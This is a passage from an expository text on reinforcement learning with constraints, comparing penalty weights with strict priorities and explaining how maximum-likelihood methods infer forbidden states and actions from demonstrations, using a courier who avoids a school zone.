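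The expected returns $J_1$ for safety and $J_2$ for speed are both linear in the shares. Plotted against each other, the attainable pairs $(J_1, J_2)$ therefore fill a convex polygon. A strict priority first goes to the edge or corner of the polygon where $J_1$ is highest and then, along that edge, to the end where $J_2$ is highest. It always finishes at a corner, which we can call $(J_1^*, J_2^*)$. The penalised objective $wJ_1 + J_2$ also reaches its maximum at a corner. It picks the same one if

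$$w > \frac{J_2(v) - J_2^*}{J_1^* - J_1(v)}$$

for every corner $v$ that is worse on safety. The fraction is the amount of speed gained at $v$ per unit of safety lost. Since there are finitely many corners, one of these ratios is the largest, and any weight above it gives the same optimum as the strict priority. With more than two criteria, one can combine the lowest two in this way and work upwards.

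For the courier, the formula gives the familiar thresholds of 2 on the ordinary map and 6 when the middle route is closed. On the icy roads, the fast road saves four minutes but raises the chance of a collision by one percentage point, so the weight on a collision must exceed 400. If the two risks differed by only one in a million, the weight would have to exceed four million. A weight that large is finite but inconvenient, because an algorithm that estimates returns from sampled trips would have to detect a four-minute difference among rare losses of four million.

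### A budget falls between the corners

An absolute ban is easier to replace with a penalty than a budget is, even though a budget is a looser constraint.

Every expected-cost budget in a finite problem has a best multiplier, a weight that converts cost into reward at the right rate. Adding the weighted cost to the reward and solving the result as an ordinary MDP can still produce a policy that exceeds the budget. Szepesvári calls the mistake of relying on this method the scalarization fallacy. For the courier with a budget of 0.1 zone entries per trip, the short route is best at any weight below 2, and the middle route is best at any weight above 2. At exactly 2, both routes are worth −6, and so is every mixture of them. The desired mixture, with one short trip in ten, is then optimal, but so is taking the short route every time, which exceeds the budget tenfold. A solver could return either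 policy. In the polygon, the budget's solution lies partway along an edge, and a weighted sum can be highest along a whole edge or at one of its ends, but not only at a point in between.

Szepesvári's remedy is to keep adjusting the weight during learning, raising it when the policy breaks the constraint and lowering it otherwise. In a simulation with two actions, where the right answer was to take each half the time, the policy settled when the weight changed faster than the policy, but kept swinging between its two extremes when the policy changed faster. According to Szepesvári, almost all the constrained-learning papers that used two speeds had made the policy change faster.

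For forbidden states, the same note uses a reward of −1 in each forbidden state and 0 elsewhere, and requires a value of at least zero. It sets this reward's discount factor to zero, which would check only the first state of the trip, but any positive factor makes the constraint cover the whole trip. Since zero is the highest possible value, the permitted policies lie along an outer edge of the polygon or at a single corner. The fastest of them is again at a corner, and a fixed weight can select it.

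Szepesvári concludes that the reward hypothesis is too limiting for problems with constraints on expected returns, because combining the rewards alone doesn't solve them. He still recommends giving priority to single-reward problems. The scheme that adjusts the weight reuses gradient methods developed for single-reward problems, so better methods for those problems also help with constrained ones.

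### When no finite weight is enough

The polygon argument applies only when there are finitely many states and actions. When a driver can choose from a continuous range of speeds, there may be no largest ratio of speed gained to safety lost.

Suppose the courier saves an amount of time $x$ by driving faster past a crossing, and the risk this adds is $x^2$. A strict priority for safety gives $x=0$. With a penalty weight $\lambda$ on risk, the courier maximises

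$$x - \lambda x^2,$$

and setting the derivative $1 - 2\lambda x$ to zero gives $x = 1/(2\lambda)$. This is above zero for every finite weight. The courier gains $x$ for a risk of $x^2$, a rate of $1/x$, which grows without limit as $x$ shrinks. Near zero the extra speed is almost free, so some of it is always worth taking.

The remaining risk is $1/(4\lambda^2)$, so doubling the weight $\lambda$ cuts it to a quarter. At a weight of 1,000 it is one in four million, which many engineers would accept. Raising the weight can bring the penalty's answer arbitrarily close to the priority's, but the two are never the same.

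A continuous choice doesn't always cause this problem. If the risk were $x$ instead of $x^2$, any weight above 1 would give $x=0$. A finite weight fails when the first small step into danger adds almost no risk, as with $x^2$. Shakerinava and colleagues compare the methods on a drawing of an agent that has to reach a target beyond an unsafe region. The penalty leads to a shorter path that cuts through the region, while the lexicographic path goes round it. They measure risk as the portion of the path inside the region. If we take that as a length and suppose the region is round, following the edge between two points is at most $\pi/2$ times as long as cutting straight across. A penalty above about 0.57 per metre inside the region therefore removes any reason to enter it.

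Any fixed penalty for entering the school zone can also fail, because a new task may offer a larger reward for entering. A designer can guard against this only if the stakes are bounded. If the rest of the return never varies by more than $D$, and each policy either certainly enters the zone or certainly avoids it, any penalty above $D$ works for every task in which the zone is avoidable. If a policy may enter with a probability as low as $p$, the penalty has to exceed $D/p$.

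Skalse and Abate describe instructions for which even a bound of this kind would not help. One is "You should always be able to return to the start state", which concerns what the agent could do, not what it does. In any one environment, an engineer can list the states from which return is possible and write an ordinary reward based on that list. But changing one road can change the list, so no single reward expresses the instruction in all environments.

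### Silver and Vamplew on scalar reward

Researchers have also debated whether a single number is a good foundation for intelligent agents in general. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed that we can understand intelligence and its associated abilities as serving to maximise reward. To minimise hunger, for example, a squirrel needs to perceive nuts, plan where to hide them and remember where they are. The game-playing program AlphaZero learned openings, tactics and endgames in Go from a reward that was 0 until the last move and then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Silver and colleagues expect such abilities to emerge in a rich enough environment under many different rewards, even +1 for each round pebble the agent collects.

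They grant that, in principle, one can induce any behaviour by choosing a suitable reward, but they intend their hypothesis to be much stronger than that. They say little about conflicting goals, but write that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, and that separate formulations for multi-objective problems are special cases whose solutions usually do not generalise.

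Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that vector rewards are the general case, since a scalar is a vector with one entry. They agree that scalar reward is enough for some abilities, including knowledge and imitation. Their mathematical objection is that a weighted sum cannot reach every good compromise. Suppose three ways of driving score (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10) on safety and speed. If the weights add up to 1, the balanced option always scores 4 and the better of the two extremes scores at least 5, so no choice of weights selects the balanced option. This matters if the agent has to strike a balance on every trip. If it may alternate between the extremes, it can average (5, 5). A strict priority on safety selects (10, 0), which a weighted sum can also select.

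Vamplew and colleagues add that no scalar can represent lexicographic preferences. That is true of the preferences, but it doesn't determine what an agent will do in a fixed, finite environment. Their argument about changing goals applies more directly to the courier. An agent that receives separate signals for minutes and zone entries can learn about both and change their relative weights later. When roadworks close the middle route, its designer can raise the weight from 3 to 7 and reuse what the agent has learned. An agent that has received only the sum cannot tell how much of it came from zone entries.

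One possible reply is that an agent trained on a single reward may develop several internal ones. Evolution selects only for reproduction, yet it produced animals with separate drives such as hunger and thirst. Vamplew and colleagues accept that an agent could develop internal rewards this way but think designing the separate rewards directly is more practical. They also compare the pebble collector to the paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical superintelligent machine that consumes all available resources to make paperclips. In the original version of their paper, they call reliance on scalar reward undesirable because of such risks. In the abstract published in 2022, they go further and call it insufficient for developing general AI aligned with human interests.

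The two sides largely answer different questions. Silver and colleagues ask which abilities arise from pursuing a reward. In a footnote, they separate this from Sutton's reward hypothesis, which is about the goals a reward can express. Bowling and colleagues draw the same distinction. A squirrel could become a skilled planner even if its reward could not express an absolute ban, so the limits of weighted sums do not refute the claim about abilities. AlphaZero's goal is easy to write as one number, so its success is weak evidence about goals that are hard to write that way.

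### Fitting a penalty to a ban

A designer can choose a heavier penalty, but inverse reinforcement learning has to estimate the penalty's weight from behaviour. Behaviour that obeys a ban does not identify any particular weight.

Suppose the courier is under a ban and the observers have only recorded trips along the middle route. They fit the maximum-entropy model with $\beta = 1$, using travel time as the nominal reward and an unknown penalty weight $w$ on entering the zone. The probability of the middle route is

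$$P(\text{middle}) = \frac{e^{-6}}{e^{-4-w} + e^{-6} + e^{-10}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{2-w} + e^{-4}}$$

| Penalty weight | Short route (through the zone) | Middle route | Long route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.9% | 11.9% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 49.5% | 49.5% | 0.9% |
| 5 | 4.7% | 93.6% | 1.7% |
| 10 | 0.03% | 98.2% | 1.8% |
| Infinite | 0 | 98.2% | 1.8% |

The probability of the observed trips rises with every increase in the penalty weight on zone entries, so the best-fitting weight is infinite. Maximum-entropy fitting sets the weights to reproduce the demonstrator's average feature counts. The courier's trips contain no zone entries, but every finite weight predicts an average above zero.

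A single violation would make the estimated weight finite. If the courier entered the zone once in a thousand trips, the best-fitting weight would be about 8.9. With one entry in a million trips, it would be about 15.8, so a thousandfold drop in the violation rate adds only about 7 to the weight. An infinite estimate doesn't prove that there is a ban, because a courier with a true weight of 15 would have a 99.8% chance of making a thousand trips without entering the zone.

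In practice, software has to return a finite number. A common way to get one is regularisation, which subtracts from the measure of fit a term that grows with the size of the weights. If that term is $0.05w^2$, the estimate is about 4.9 with ten trips and still only about 9 with a thousand. These estimates depend on the regularisation term and the amount of data as much as on anything the courier wants.

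With a regularised weight of 5, the model predicts that a courier who never enters the school zone will do so on 4.7% of trips. A planner that always picks the best route would still avoid the zone on the original map, because the short route is worth −9 and the middle one −6. But if a new task offers a bonus of 6 for a delivery on the short route, that route is worth $-4 - 5 + 6 = -3$. The planner then sends the van through the school zone, which the courier under the ban would refuse to enter. Any bonus above 3 would have the same effect.

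With an infinite weight, the model gives the short route a probability of zero and gives the other two the same probabilities they would have if the short route were missing from the map. The observers can therefore leave out the weight and check how well the trips fit a map without the short route. Deleting that route raises the probability of each observed trip from 11.9% to 98.2%.

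## Finding the most likely constraints from demonstrations

Checking a single deletion is easy when the observers already suspect the school zone, but a real map may have thousands of streets, turns and types of road to check. Scobee and Sastry's search method, presented in 2020 at the machine-learning conference ICLR, ranks possible bans by how much each would raise the probability of the recorded trips. It adds the top-ranked ban to the map, ranks the rest again, and repeats until another ban would make little difference.

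### What the method needs

The method takes a set of demonstrations, a known reward, and a nominal MDP, which is a model of the world without the unknown constraints. The nominal model can be generic, like the car model with speeds up to 500 km/h, or it can be a baseline that describes the same system at an earlier time. With a baseline, any constraints the method finds are new since that time, and ordinary IRL can infer the reward from the earlier behaviour. For example, if the observers had recorded the courier before the school opened, they could learn from those trips how the courier values time and then look for new constraints.

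The simplest constraints forbid one state $s_i$, one action $a_i$ or one feature $\phi_i$:

$$C_{s_i}=\{(s,a): s=s_i\} \qquad C_{a_i}=\{(s,a): a=a_i\} \qquad C_{\phi_i}=\{(s,a): \phi_i(s,a)>0\}$$

A state constraint might close one street, and an action constraint might rule out U-turns everywhere. A feature constraint rules out everything with a given property, such as every street with a school. Scobee and Sastry also give each state and each action its own yes-or-no feature. This turns state and action constraints into feature constraints, so a single score can rank all the candidate constraints.

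The method also deletes actions that lead to dead ends, so banning one thing can also rule out others. For example, if a one-way lane leads only into the school zone, banning the zone also closes the lane.

Dead ends are harder to handle when outcomes are random, because an action may lead to one only some of the time. In an appendix, Scobee and Sastry assume that only successful trips are recorded. If a turn leads to a dead end 10% of the time, a tenth of the trips that include it are missing from the data. They therefore rescale the probabilities of the turn's other outcomes to add up to 1, and lower the predicted frequency of the turn itself. These changes describe how the recorded trips would look and leave the roads themselves unchanged.

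### Why the best ban removes the most probability

Scobee and Sastry treat all the constraint sets under consideration as equally plausible before they look at the data. By Bayes' rule, the most probable set is then the one that makes the demonstrations most likely. Under the maximum-entropy model, with $\beta$ folded into the reward, the likelihood of $N$ independent demonstrations $\mathcal{D}$ given a constraint set $C$ is

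$$P(\mathcal{D} \mid C) = \frac{1}{Z(C)^N}\prod_{\xi\in\mathcal{D}} e^{R(\xi)}$$

if $C$ permits every demonstration, and zero otherwise. The reward is known and a ban doesn't change the reward of any permitted trip, so the product on the right is fixed. Only $Z(C)$ can change. It is the sum of $e^{R}$ over all permitted trajectories, so each trajectory that the ban removes makes it smaller.

Let $m$ be the total probability that the nominal model gave to the removed trajectories. Then $Z(C)$ is $1-m$ times its original value, and the likelihood of the demonstrations rises by a factor of

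$$\left(\frac{1}{1-m}\right)^{N}.$$

The best constraint set is therefore the one with the largest $m$ that removes none of the demonstrations. Scobee and Sastry write this as

$$C^* = \arg\max_{C}\; P(\Xi^-_C) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathcal{D}\cap\Xi^-_C=\emptyset,$$

where $\Xi^-_C$ is the set of trajectories that $C$ makes impossible, so that $P(\Xi^-_C)$ is $m$.

The evidence for a ban thus comes from trips that the nominal model predicts but that never occur. For the courier at $\beta=1$, the model predicts that 87.9% of trips take the short route. If no recorded trip takes it, banning it makes a single recorded trip about 8.3 times more likely, and ten recorded trips together about 1.5 billion times more likely. The model predicts that only 0.2% of trips take the long route, so its absence is almost no evidence that it is banned.

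### Forbidding everything unseen

Adding a constraint that no demonstration violates can never lower the demonstrations' likelihood. If the method could forbid any set of state-action pairs, it would forbid every pair that doesn't appear in the data. The courier would be left with the middle route, which the model would then predict with certainty. This fits the trips perfectly but doesn't reveal the courier's rules, because the method would also forbid every street that the courier has had no reason to use.

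One way to prevent this is to consider only constraints from a library of plausible ones. Scobee (2020), in *Approaches to Safety in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of unsafe regions calculated by reachability analysis, which finds the states a system can reach from a given starting point. Another way is to subtract a penalty for the size of the constraint set, as Liu and colleagues do when they restate the problem in their survey. Their example is a path that bends round the middle of a map. A forbidden region in the middle explains why the traveller accepted a longer route, whereas forbidden regions at the top and bottom explain very little.

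Searching for the best set of limited size takes a lot of computation. The grid in Scobee and Sastry's first experiment has 81 cells, 8 moves and 3 features, which gives 92 single constraints. These have about $5\times10^{27}$ possible combinations. Scobee and Sastry avoid the search by choosing one constraint at a time and stopping early.

### Counting trips instead of visits

To rank the candidates, the method must calculate the share of trips that would touch each state, action or feature at least once. Listing all possible trips is impractical because their number grows exponentially with their length.

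Ziebart and colleagues had already avoided this problem by using one backward pass through time and one forward pass. The backward pass adds up $e^R$ over all the ways of continuing from each state. An action's probability is the share of this total that goes through it. The forward pass starts every trip at its origin, uses these probabilities to spread the trips across the map, and records how many are in each state at each time.

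Adding up these records gives the expected number of visits, which is not quite what constraint inference needs. If one trip in ten circles the school five times, the average is 0.5 visits per trip, but a ban would remove only 10% of trips. Scobee and Sastry therefore change the forward pass. For each state $s$ and time $t$, they keep the share of all trips that are there, $D_{s,t}$, and the share that are there and have already touched the feature, $\Phi_{s,t}$. Taking an action $a$ that has the feature can add only the difference:

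$$\Delta\Phi_{s,t}(a) = \tilde\phi(s,a)\,\big(D_{s,t}-\Phi_{s,t}\big)$$

Here $\tilde\phi(s,a)$ is 1 if the action has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. The updated shares then move on to the next states:

$$\Phi_{s',t+1}=\sum_{s,a}\big(\Phi_{s,t}+\Delta\Phi_{s,t}(a)\big)\,\pi(a\mid s,t)\,P(s'\mid s,a)$$

Suppose 10% of trips are at a junction and 3% of all trips reached it through a school zone. If every trip at the junction then turns into another school zone, the share of trips that have touched a school zone rises by 7 percentage points. After the last step, the sum of $\Phi$ over all states is the probability $m$ that a ban on the feature would remove. One forward pass can calculate $m$ for every candidate. The method then discards the candidates that any demonstration touches and picks the remaining one with the highest $m$.

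### Adding one ban at a time

After each choice, the method deletes the forbidden actions, recalculates the probabilities on the smaller map, and searches for the next ban. It is greedy, meaning it always takes the best next step without accounting for the steps' combined effect.

Scobee and Sastry point out that this is a version of the maximum coverage problem, in which one has to pick a fixed number of sets that together cover as much as possible. Here, each ban covers the trips that it would remove, and each trip counts in proportion to its probability. Finding the best combination is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves large cases efficiently, but the greedy method comes with a guarantee. After $i$ choices, the probability it has removed is at least

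$$1-\left(\frac{i-1}{i}\right)^i$$

times the most that any $i$ of the candidate bans could remove. The factor is 100% for one ban, 75% for two and about 70% for three. It falls towards $1-1/e$, or about 63%, which is the figure that Hochbaum and Pathria (1998) give in *Analysis of the greedy approach in problems of maximum k‐coverage*.

The lecture notes *Maximum Coverage, Set Cover* contain the main step of the proof. Suppose the best $i$ bans would remove $M$ in total, and the greedy method has removed $y$ so far. Together, the best bans would remove at least $M-y$ of what remains, so at least one of them would remove at least $(M-y)/i$. The greedy choice removes at least as much. Each step therefore closes at least $1/i$ of the gap between $y$ and $M$, and after $i$ steps the gap is at most $((i-1)/i)^i$ of $M$.

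The guarantee covers only how much probability the bans remove, so the greedy method can still choose the wrong bans. Suppose a larger city has four routes that the courier never takes, with nominal probabilities of 20%, 25%, 25% and 20%. The first and second go through a tunnel, the third and fourth use a motorway, and the second and third cross a bridge. If the courier is avoiding the tunnel and the motorway, banning those two removes all four routes, or 90% of the probability. But the greedy method bans the bridge first, because that removes 50%, while banning the tunnel or the motorway removes 45%. It then bans the tunnel and the motorway in turn, which brings the total to 70% and then 90%. The ban on the bridge is now unnecessary, but the algorithm never withdraws a ban.

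The scoring also favours broad bans. Forbidding every street with a school removes at least as much probability as forbidding one of those streets, so the broader ban never scores lower unless a demonstration violates it. Limiting the number of bans doesn't correct this, because a ban on a feature counts as one constraint however many streets have it.

### When to stop

One could stop adding bans when the demonstrations become probable enough. But the probability of a whole set of demonstrations shrinks as the set grows, even if the model predicts each trip equally well. Scobee and Sastry instead use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the predicted distribution of trips, $P_C$, is from the observed one, $P_\mathcal{D}$:

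$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_\mathcal{D}\,\|\,P_C)=\sum_{\xi}P_\mathcal{D}(\xi)\,\ln\frac{P_\mathcal{D}(\xi)}{P_C(\xi)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions match. The method stops when the best remaining ban would lower the divergence by no more than a threshold, which Scobee and Sastry set at 0.1 in both their experiments.

This threshold determines what share of the predicted trips a ban must remove to be added. A ban that rules out none of the demonstrations raises the probability of every recorded trip by the same factor, $1/(1-m)$, where $m$ is now the share of currently predicted trips that the ban would remove. The divergence therefore falls by $-\ln(1-m)$, which is also the average gain in log-likelihood per trip. With a threshold of 0.1, the method adds a ban only if it removes more than 9.5% of the predicted trips. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement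 learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rule and gives a usual range of 0.01 to 2 for the threshold, which corresponds to removing between 1% and 86% of the predicted trips.

For the courier, the calculation takes two rounds:

| Bans | Short route | Middle route | Long route | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.9% | 11.9% | 0.2% | 2.13 |
| School zone | 0 | 98.2% | 1.8% | 0.018 |
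| School zone and long route | 0 | 100% | 0 | 0 |

The courier uses the middle route, so the method does not consider forbidding it. In the first round, the method forbids the zone because this lowers the divergence by 2.11, while forbidding the long route would lower it by only about 0.002. In the second round, forbidding the long route would lower the divergence by 0.018, which is below the threshold, so the method stops.

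### Bans on unattractive options

Stopping there is correct if the courier avoids the long route only because it is slow. If the employer has also forbidden the route, perhaps because it crosses a toll bridge, the recorded trips would look the same and the method would miss the ban.

The drop in divergence is 0.018 whether the observers have recorded one trip along the middle route or ten thousand. But if the model gives the long route a probability of 1.8%, its absence from ten thousand trips would suggest that a constraint rules it out.

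*Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference* (2021) offers a measure of confidence that does grow with the number of trips. Suppose there is at most one constraint left to find. If $p$ is its prior probability and $m$ is the share of trips that would violate it by chance if it didn't exist, Bayes' rule gives its probability after $N$ trips without a violation:

$$P(\text{ban}\mid N\text{ trips})=\frac{p}{p+(1-m)^N(1-p)}$$

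The paper has a minus sign in the denominator, which would produce probabilities above 1. With a plus sign instead and a prior of 10%, the probability that the school zone is banned is 48% after one trip and 98% after three. Once the zone is removed from the map, the probability that the long route is banned is 12% after ten trips, 41% after a hundred and 96% after three hundred.

That confidence depends on the model being right about how often couriers take slow routes for no reason. A more careful courier, with $\beta=2$, would choose the long route over the middle one on only about one trip in 3,000. The observers would then learn almost nothing from 300 trips that didn't use the long route.

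The KL rule depends on the same assumption. At $\beta=0.5$, the long route would make up 11.9% of predicted trips once the zone was closed. Forbidding it would lower the divergence by 0.127, which exceeds the threshold, so the method would forbid it too. Only the product of $\beta$ and the reward matters, so observers who measured travel time in units of two minutes and left $\beta$ at 1 would get this extra ban from the same trips. The scale of the nominal reward therefore needs as much care as its shape. In an experiment with human walkers, Scobee and Sastry learned the reward, including its scale, from earlier walks.

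### False and missing bans on a grid

Scobee and Sastry first tested the method on a simulated 9-by-9 grid. The agent starts in the bottom-left corner and has to reach the bottom-right corner, moving one cell at a time in any of eight directions. Its reward is minus the distance it travels. Some cells have a "green" or "blue" feature. The true environment has state, action and feature constraints that are all missing from the nominal model. From 100 simulated demonstrations, the method selected one feature, then one action, then four cells, all of which matched true constraints.

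The method missed other constraints, including a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. An agent whose goal lies to the right would hardly ever make that move even if it were allowed, so its absence from the demonstrations was little evidence of a ban.

They then varied the threshold and the number of demonstrations, averaging the results over ten independent draws. Lowering the threshold raised the share of selected constraints that were false, and adding demonstrations reduced it. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the predictions could match the data very closely even though many of the selected constraints were false. They chose a threshold of 0.1 because it still produced a good fit and, given enough demonstrations, kept false constraints rare.

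This pattern arises because a permitted cell becomes a candidate when all the demonstrations happen to miss it. A cell at the threshold of 0.1 lies on 9.5% of predicted trips. Ten independent trips all miss it with probability 37%, and a hundred with probability below one in 20,000. In general, $N$ trips all miss a cell at threshold $d$ with probability $e^{-dN}$. A map has many cells, so some false bans are likely with ten demonstrations. With a hundred, the observers could use a much lower threshold and might find some of the weaker constraints that 0.1 leaves out.

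Shah and colleagues found similar errors in their extension of the method, which also learns what different travellers prefer. On a 6-by-6 grid, they simulated ten trips by a traveller who likes grass and ten by one who likes rocks. Both had to stay out of water. The method found the water, but it also forbade some ordinary cells that neither traveller had visited. In 50 repetitions with new random demonstrations, an average of 13% of the cells it forbade were actually permitted, and it missed about 5% of the cells that should have been forbidden. They note that forbidding an unvisited cell on a good route increases the likelihood a lot, but forbidding one in an outlying area barely changes it.

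McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, found the same weakness in a version of the method that handles random outcomes. They ran it on 100 simulated trips. The first few constraints it added greatly increased the likelihood, but the gains fell off after the fourth. The sixth was false and lay on the edge of the area the trips had covered. The method had not found the true constraints outside that area.

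### Walking round an obstacle

Scobee and Sastry also used recordings of 16 volunteers walking round an obstacle on the floor. They divided the floor into one-foot squares and looked only for forbidden squares. They obtained the nominal reward by applying maximum-entropy IRL to walks across the same floor without the obstacle.

The method correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle of the floor. It didn't mark every square, but the ones it marked made walking through the rest unlikely. Once a few banned squares block the way, banning the squares behind them removes little more probability, so the method is unlikely to add them. With a lower threshold, it might have marked the rest, but it would have risked more false bans. Even at a threshold of 0.1, it marked three squares outside the obstacle.

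In his dissertation, Scobee compared predictions based on the inferred squares with predictions based on the obstacle's true outline. The inferred squares, including the three false ones, matched the walks better. They shifted more of the predicted walks to the left of the obstacle, where the volunteers tended to go. Scobee suggests that something outside the model influenced the walkers. If they simply preferred the left side, the distance-based reward could not express this, so the method represented a mild preference as an absolute ban. The better fit is not evidence that the three false squares were actually off limits.

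### Known rewards, certain outcomes and clean data

The same mistake can occur whenever the nominal reward leaves something out. Suppose the short route is steep, and the courier counts the extra fuel as three more minutes of driving. The short route is then worth −7 and the middle one −6, so the courier would prefer the middle route even without a ban. Observers who count only minutes would still calculate a drop in divergence of 2.11 and forbid the zone. The method takes the rewards as given, so it can explain a route's absence from the demonstrations only by ruling the route out.

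Because it uses the maximum-entropy formula, the method also assumes that each action has only one possible outcome. Scobee and Sastry leave a full treatment of random outcomes to later work.

A single violation in the demonstrations is enough to rule out a constraint. If the courier strays into the school zone once in a thousand trips, the method can no longer infer a ban on the whole zone, even though the other 999 trips avoided it. It may infer a weaker ban instead. If the zone consists of two streets and the stray trip used only one, the method can still forbid the other street. A finite penalty weight can account for the same trip as a rare mistake.

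Scobee points out that this amounts to requiring a label on every trip confirming that it followed the rules, and that observers may not have such labels. Anyone who removed the trips that broke the rules must have known the rules, or at least been able to recognise a violation.

Later methods relax each of these assumptions, but it is still common to assume known rewards and clean data. The algorithm in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) learns how actions change the state, but in the main setting it is still given the reward and only demonstrations that obey the constraints.

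## Imperfect demonstrators, chance and continuous spaces

Ordinary driving does not fit the assumptions of Scobee and Sastry's method. Traffic makes travel times uncertain, positions and speeds vary continuously, and drivers sometimes break rules they usually follow. Uncertain outcomes require a different formula for the probability of a trip, and continuous spaces mostly require a different way to calculate it. Occasional violations are harder to handle because they make it unclear what counts as a constraint.

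### When luck decides

Suppose the courier has two roads to a customer. The main road always takes six minutes. The other crosses a drawbridge that is equally likely to be up or down. That road takes two minutes if the bridge is down and 16 if it is up. The average is nine minutes, so a sensible courier nearly always uses the main road.

The original formula predicts the opposite. In Ziebart and colleagues' approximation for random outcomes, a trip's weight is $e^{R}$ times the probability of its outcomes. At $\beta=1$, a lucky crossing has a weight of $0.5e^{-2}$, about 27 times the main road's $e^{-6}$. The model therefore predicts that the courier takes the bridge road on 96% of trips and finds the bridge down on almost all of them. This is because it weights complete trips, as if the courier could choose the bridge's position as well as the road. An observer who saw only main-road trips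 would calculate that banning the bridge lowers the divergence by 3.3, and would wrongly conclude that the bridge was off limits.

McPherson, Stocking and Sastry correct this in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* by using maximum causal entropy. The model still spreads probability as evenly as it can, but each choice may depend only on what the demonstrator has seen so far. Working backwards from the end of the trip, it calculates

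$$Q_t(s,a) = r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V_{t+1}(s')\big], \qquad V_t(s) = \ln \sum_{a\ \text{permitted}} e^{Q_t(s,a)},$$

and the probability of an action is $e^{Q_t(s,a)-V_t(s)}$. The model now averages over luck before it takes the exponential. The bridge road is worth −9 and the main road −6, so the courier takes the bridge on 4.7% of trips. Forbidding it would lower the divergence by only 0.05, which is below the usual threshold of 0.1. When every action has a single outcome, the formula reduces to the original one.

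To score a ban, McPherson and colleagues compare the starting value $V$ with and without it. The ratio $F = e^{V_{\text{ban}} - V_{\text{no ban}}}$ takes over the role of $1-m$, the share of predicted trips that survive the ban, and the likelihood of each demonstration rises by a factor of $1/F$. The ratio has its own backward recursion:

$$F_t(s) = \sum_a P(a \mid s)\,\Phi(s,a)\, \exp\!\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\ln F_{t+1}(s')\big]\Big)$$

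Here $\Phi(s,a)$ is 1 if the ban permits the action and 0 otherwise. One backward pass gives the ratio for every candidate, so random outcomes do not increase the computation's order of growth.

A ban on a state also needs a new definition, because a courier on an icy road may slide into the school zone without choosing to. McPherson and colleagues use a chance constraint, which forbids any action whose probability of leading directly to state $x$ exceeds a limit $\psi(x)$. A limit of 0 bans the state absolutely, and a limit of 1 imposes no constraint. Lower limits always fit better, so the method sets each one as low as the demonstrations allow. If the riskiest turn the courier chose had a 5% chance of ending in the zone, the limit is 5%.

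An accidental slide therefore no longer rules out the constraint. But a single reckless turn in the data permanently raises the limit. The limit also applies to each step separately, so the risk accumulates over a route. A courier who makes ten turns with a 5% risk each has a 40% chance of entering the zone at least once.

In the simulated test, each move on a grid had a 10% chance of going in one of the other seven directions. McPherson and colleagues set the limit at 25% for all constraints, true and candidate. Away from the edges, a move reaches its intended cell 90% of the time and each other neighbour about 1.4% of the time, so every limit between those two figures forbids the same moves. The test therefore shows that the method can find forbidden cells despite random slips, but provides little evidence about whether the method can measure a demonstrator's tolerance for risk. The test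 also assumes that demonstrators know the odds and average over them correctly. McPherson and colleagues suggest that models of how people misjudge risk might suit human experts better.

### Sampling trips instead of counting them

A car's position and speed are continuous, so nobody can list its states. One solution is to divide them into cells. *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference* does this for a pendulum by simulating each control input for a short time from the centre of each cell and noting where the pendulum ends up. It also records every candidate region the pendulum passes through, so that a move between cells cannot skip over a forbidden region. However, different starting points in the same cell can lead to different places, and the number of cells grows quickly with the number of dimensions. With ten divisions per dimension, a pendulum's angle and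 speed need 100 cells, while a car described by four numbers needs 10,000.

Stocking, McPherson and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference on Continuous State Spaces*, avoid the cells by sampling. The score of a ban depends only on the share of unconstrained trips that would violate it, and one can estimate that share by simulating many trips and counting. To generate them, a neural network learns a policy $\pi$ that maximises

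$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\pi}\Big[R(\xi) - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\ln \pi(\xi)\Big].$$

The second term rewards variety, and the best policy reproduces the maximum-entropy model. With 10,000 independent trips, the chance that the estimated share is off by more than two percentage points is below one in a thousand. This covers only sampling error, and an imperfect policy can add further error.

Stocking and colleagues can rank all the candidate regions before seeing any demonstrations. When a demonstration arrives, they only have to cross out the regions it touches. They still need a list of candidates, a known reward and deterministic outcomes. They also limit the agent to a discrete set of actions, because the usual continuous policies tend to cover only one way of doing the task.

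A very careful demonstrator, with a high $\beta$, also causes difficulty because almost all simulated trips follow the best route, leaving too few others to compare the bans. Stocking and colleagues therefore simulate a more careless demonstrator, with $\beta_s$ instead of the true $\beta_d$, and correct for the difference by weighting each permitted trip by $e^{(\beta_d-\beta_s)R}$.

On the pendulum, with 100 candidate regions, sampling ranked the true one among the most likely after a few demonstrations. Near the pendulum's stable resting point, it did about as well as using cells, and it did better where the motion was unstable. In another test, a person steered a one-tenth-scale car round an obstacle by remote control. Using each of seven runs separately, the method chose among 28 regions of the track. It chose the region closest to the obstacle three times and a neighbouring one four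 times, because in those four runs the driver had turned earlier than necessary. The reward did not include the driver's preference for a safety margin, so the method accounted for the margin by inferring a constraint in slightly the wrong place.

### A neural network for what is permitted

Anwar and colleagues do without the list of candidates. Their neural network gives each state-action pair a feasibility $\zeta_\theta(s,a)$ between 0 and 1, and the feasibility of a trip, $\zeta_\theta(\tau)$, is the product over its steps. This product replaces the yes-or-no test of whether the trip obeys the constraints. The gradient of the log-likelihood, which gives the direction in which to change the network's parameters $\theta$, is then

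$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_\theta \ln \zeta_\theta(\tau_i) \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \ln \zeta_\theta(\tau)\big],$$

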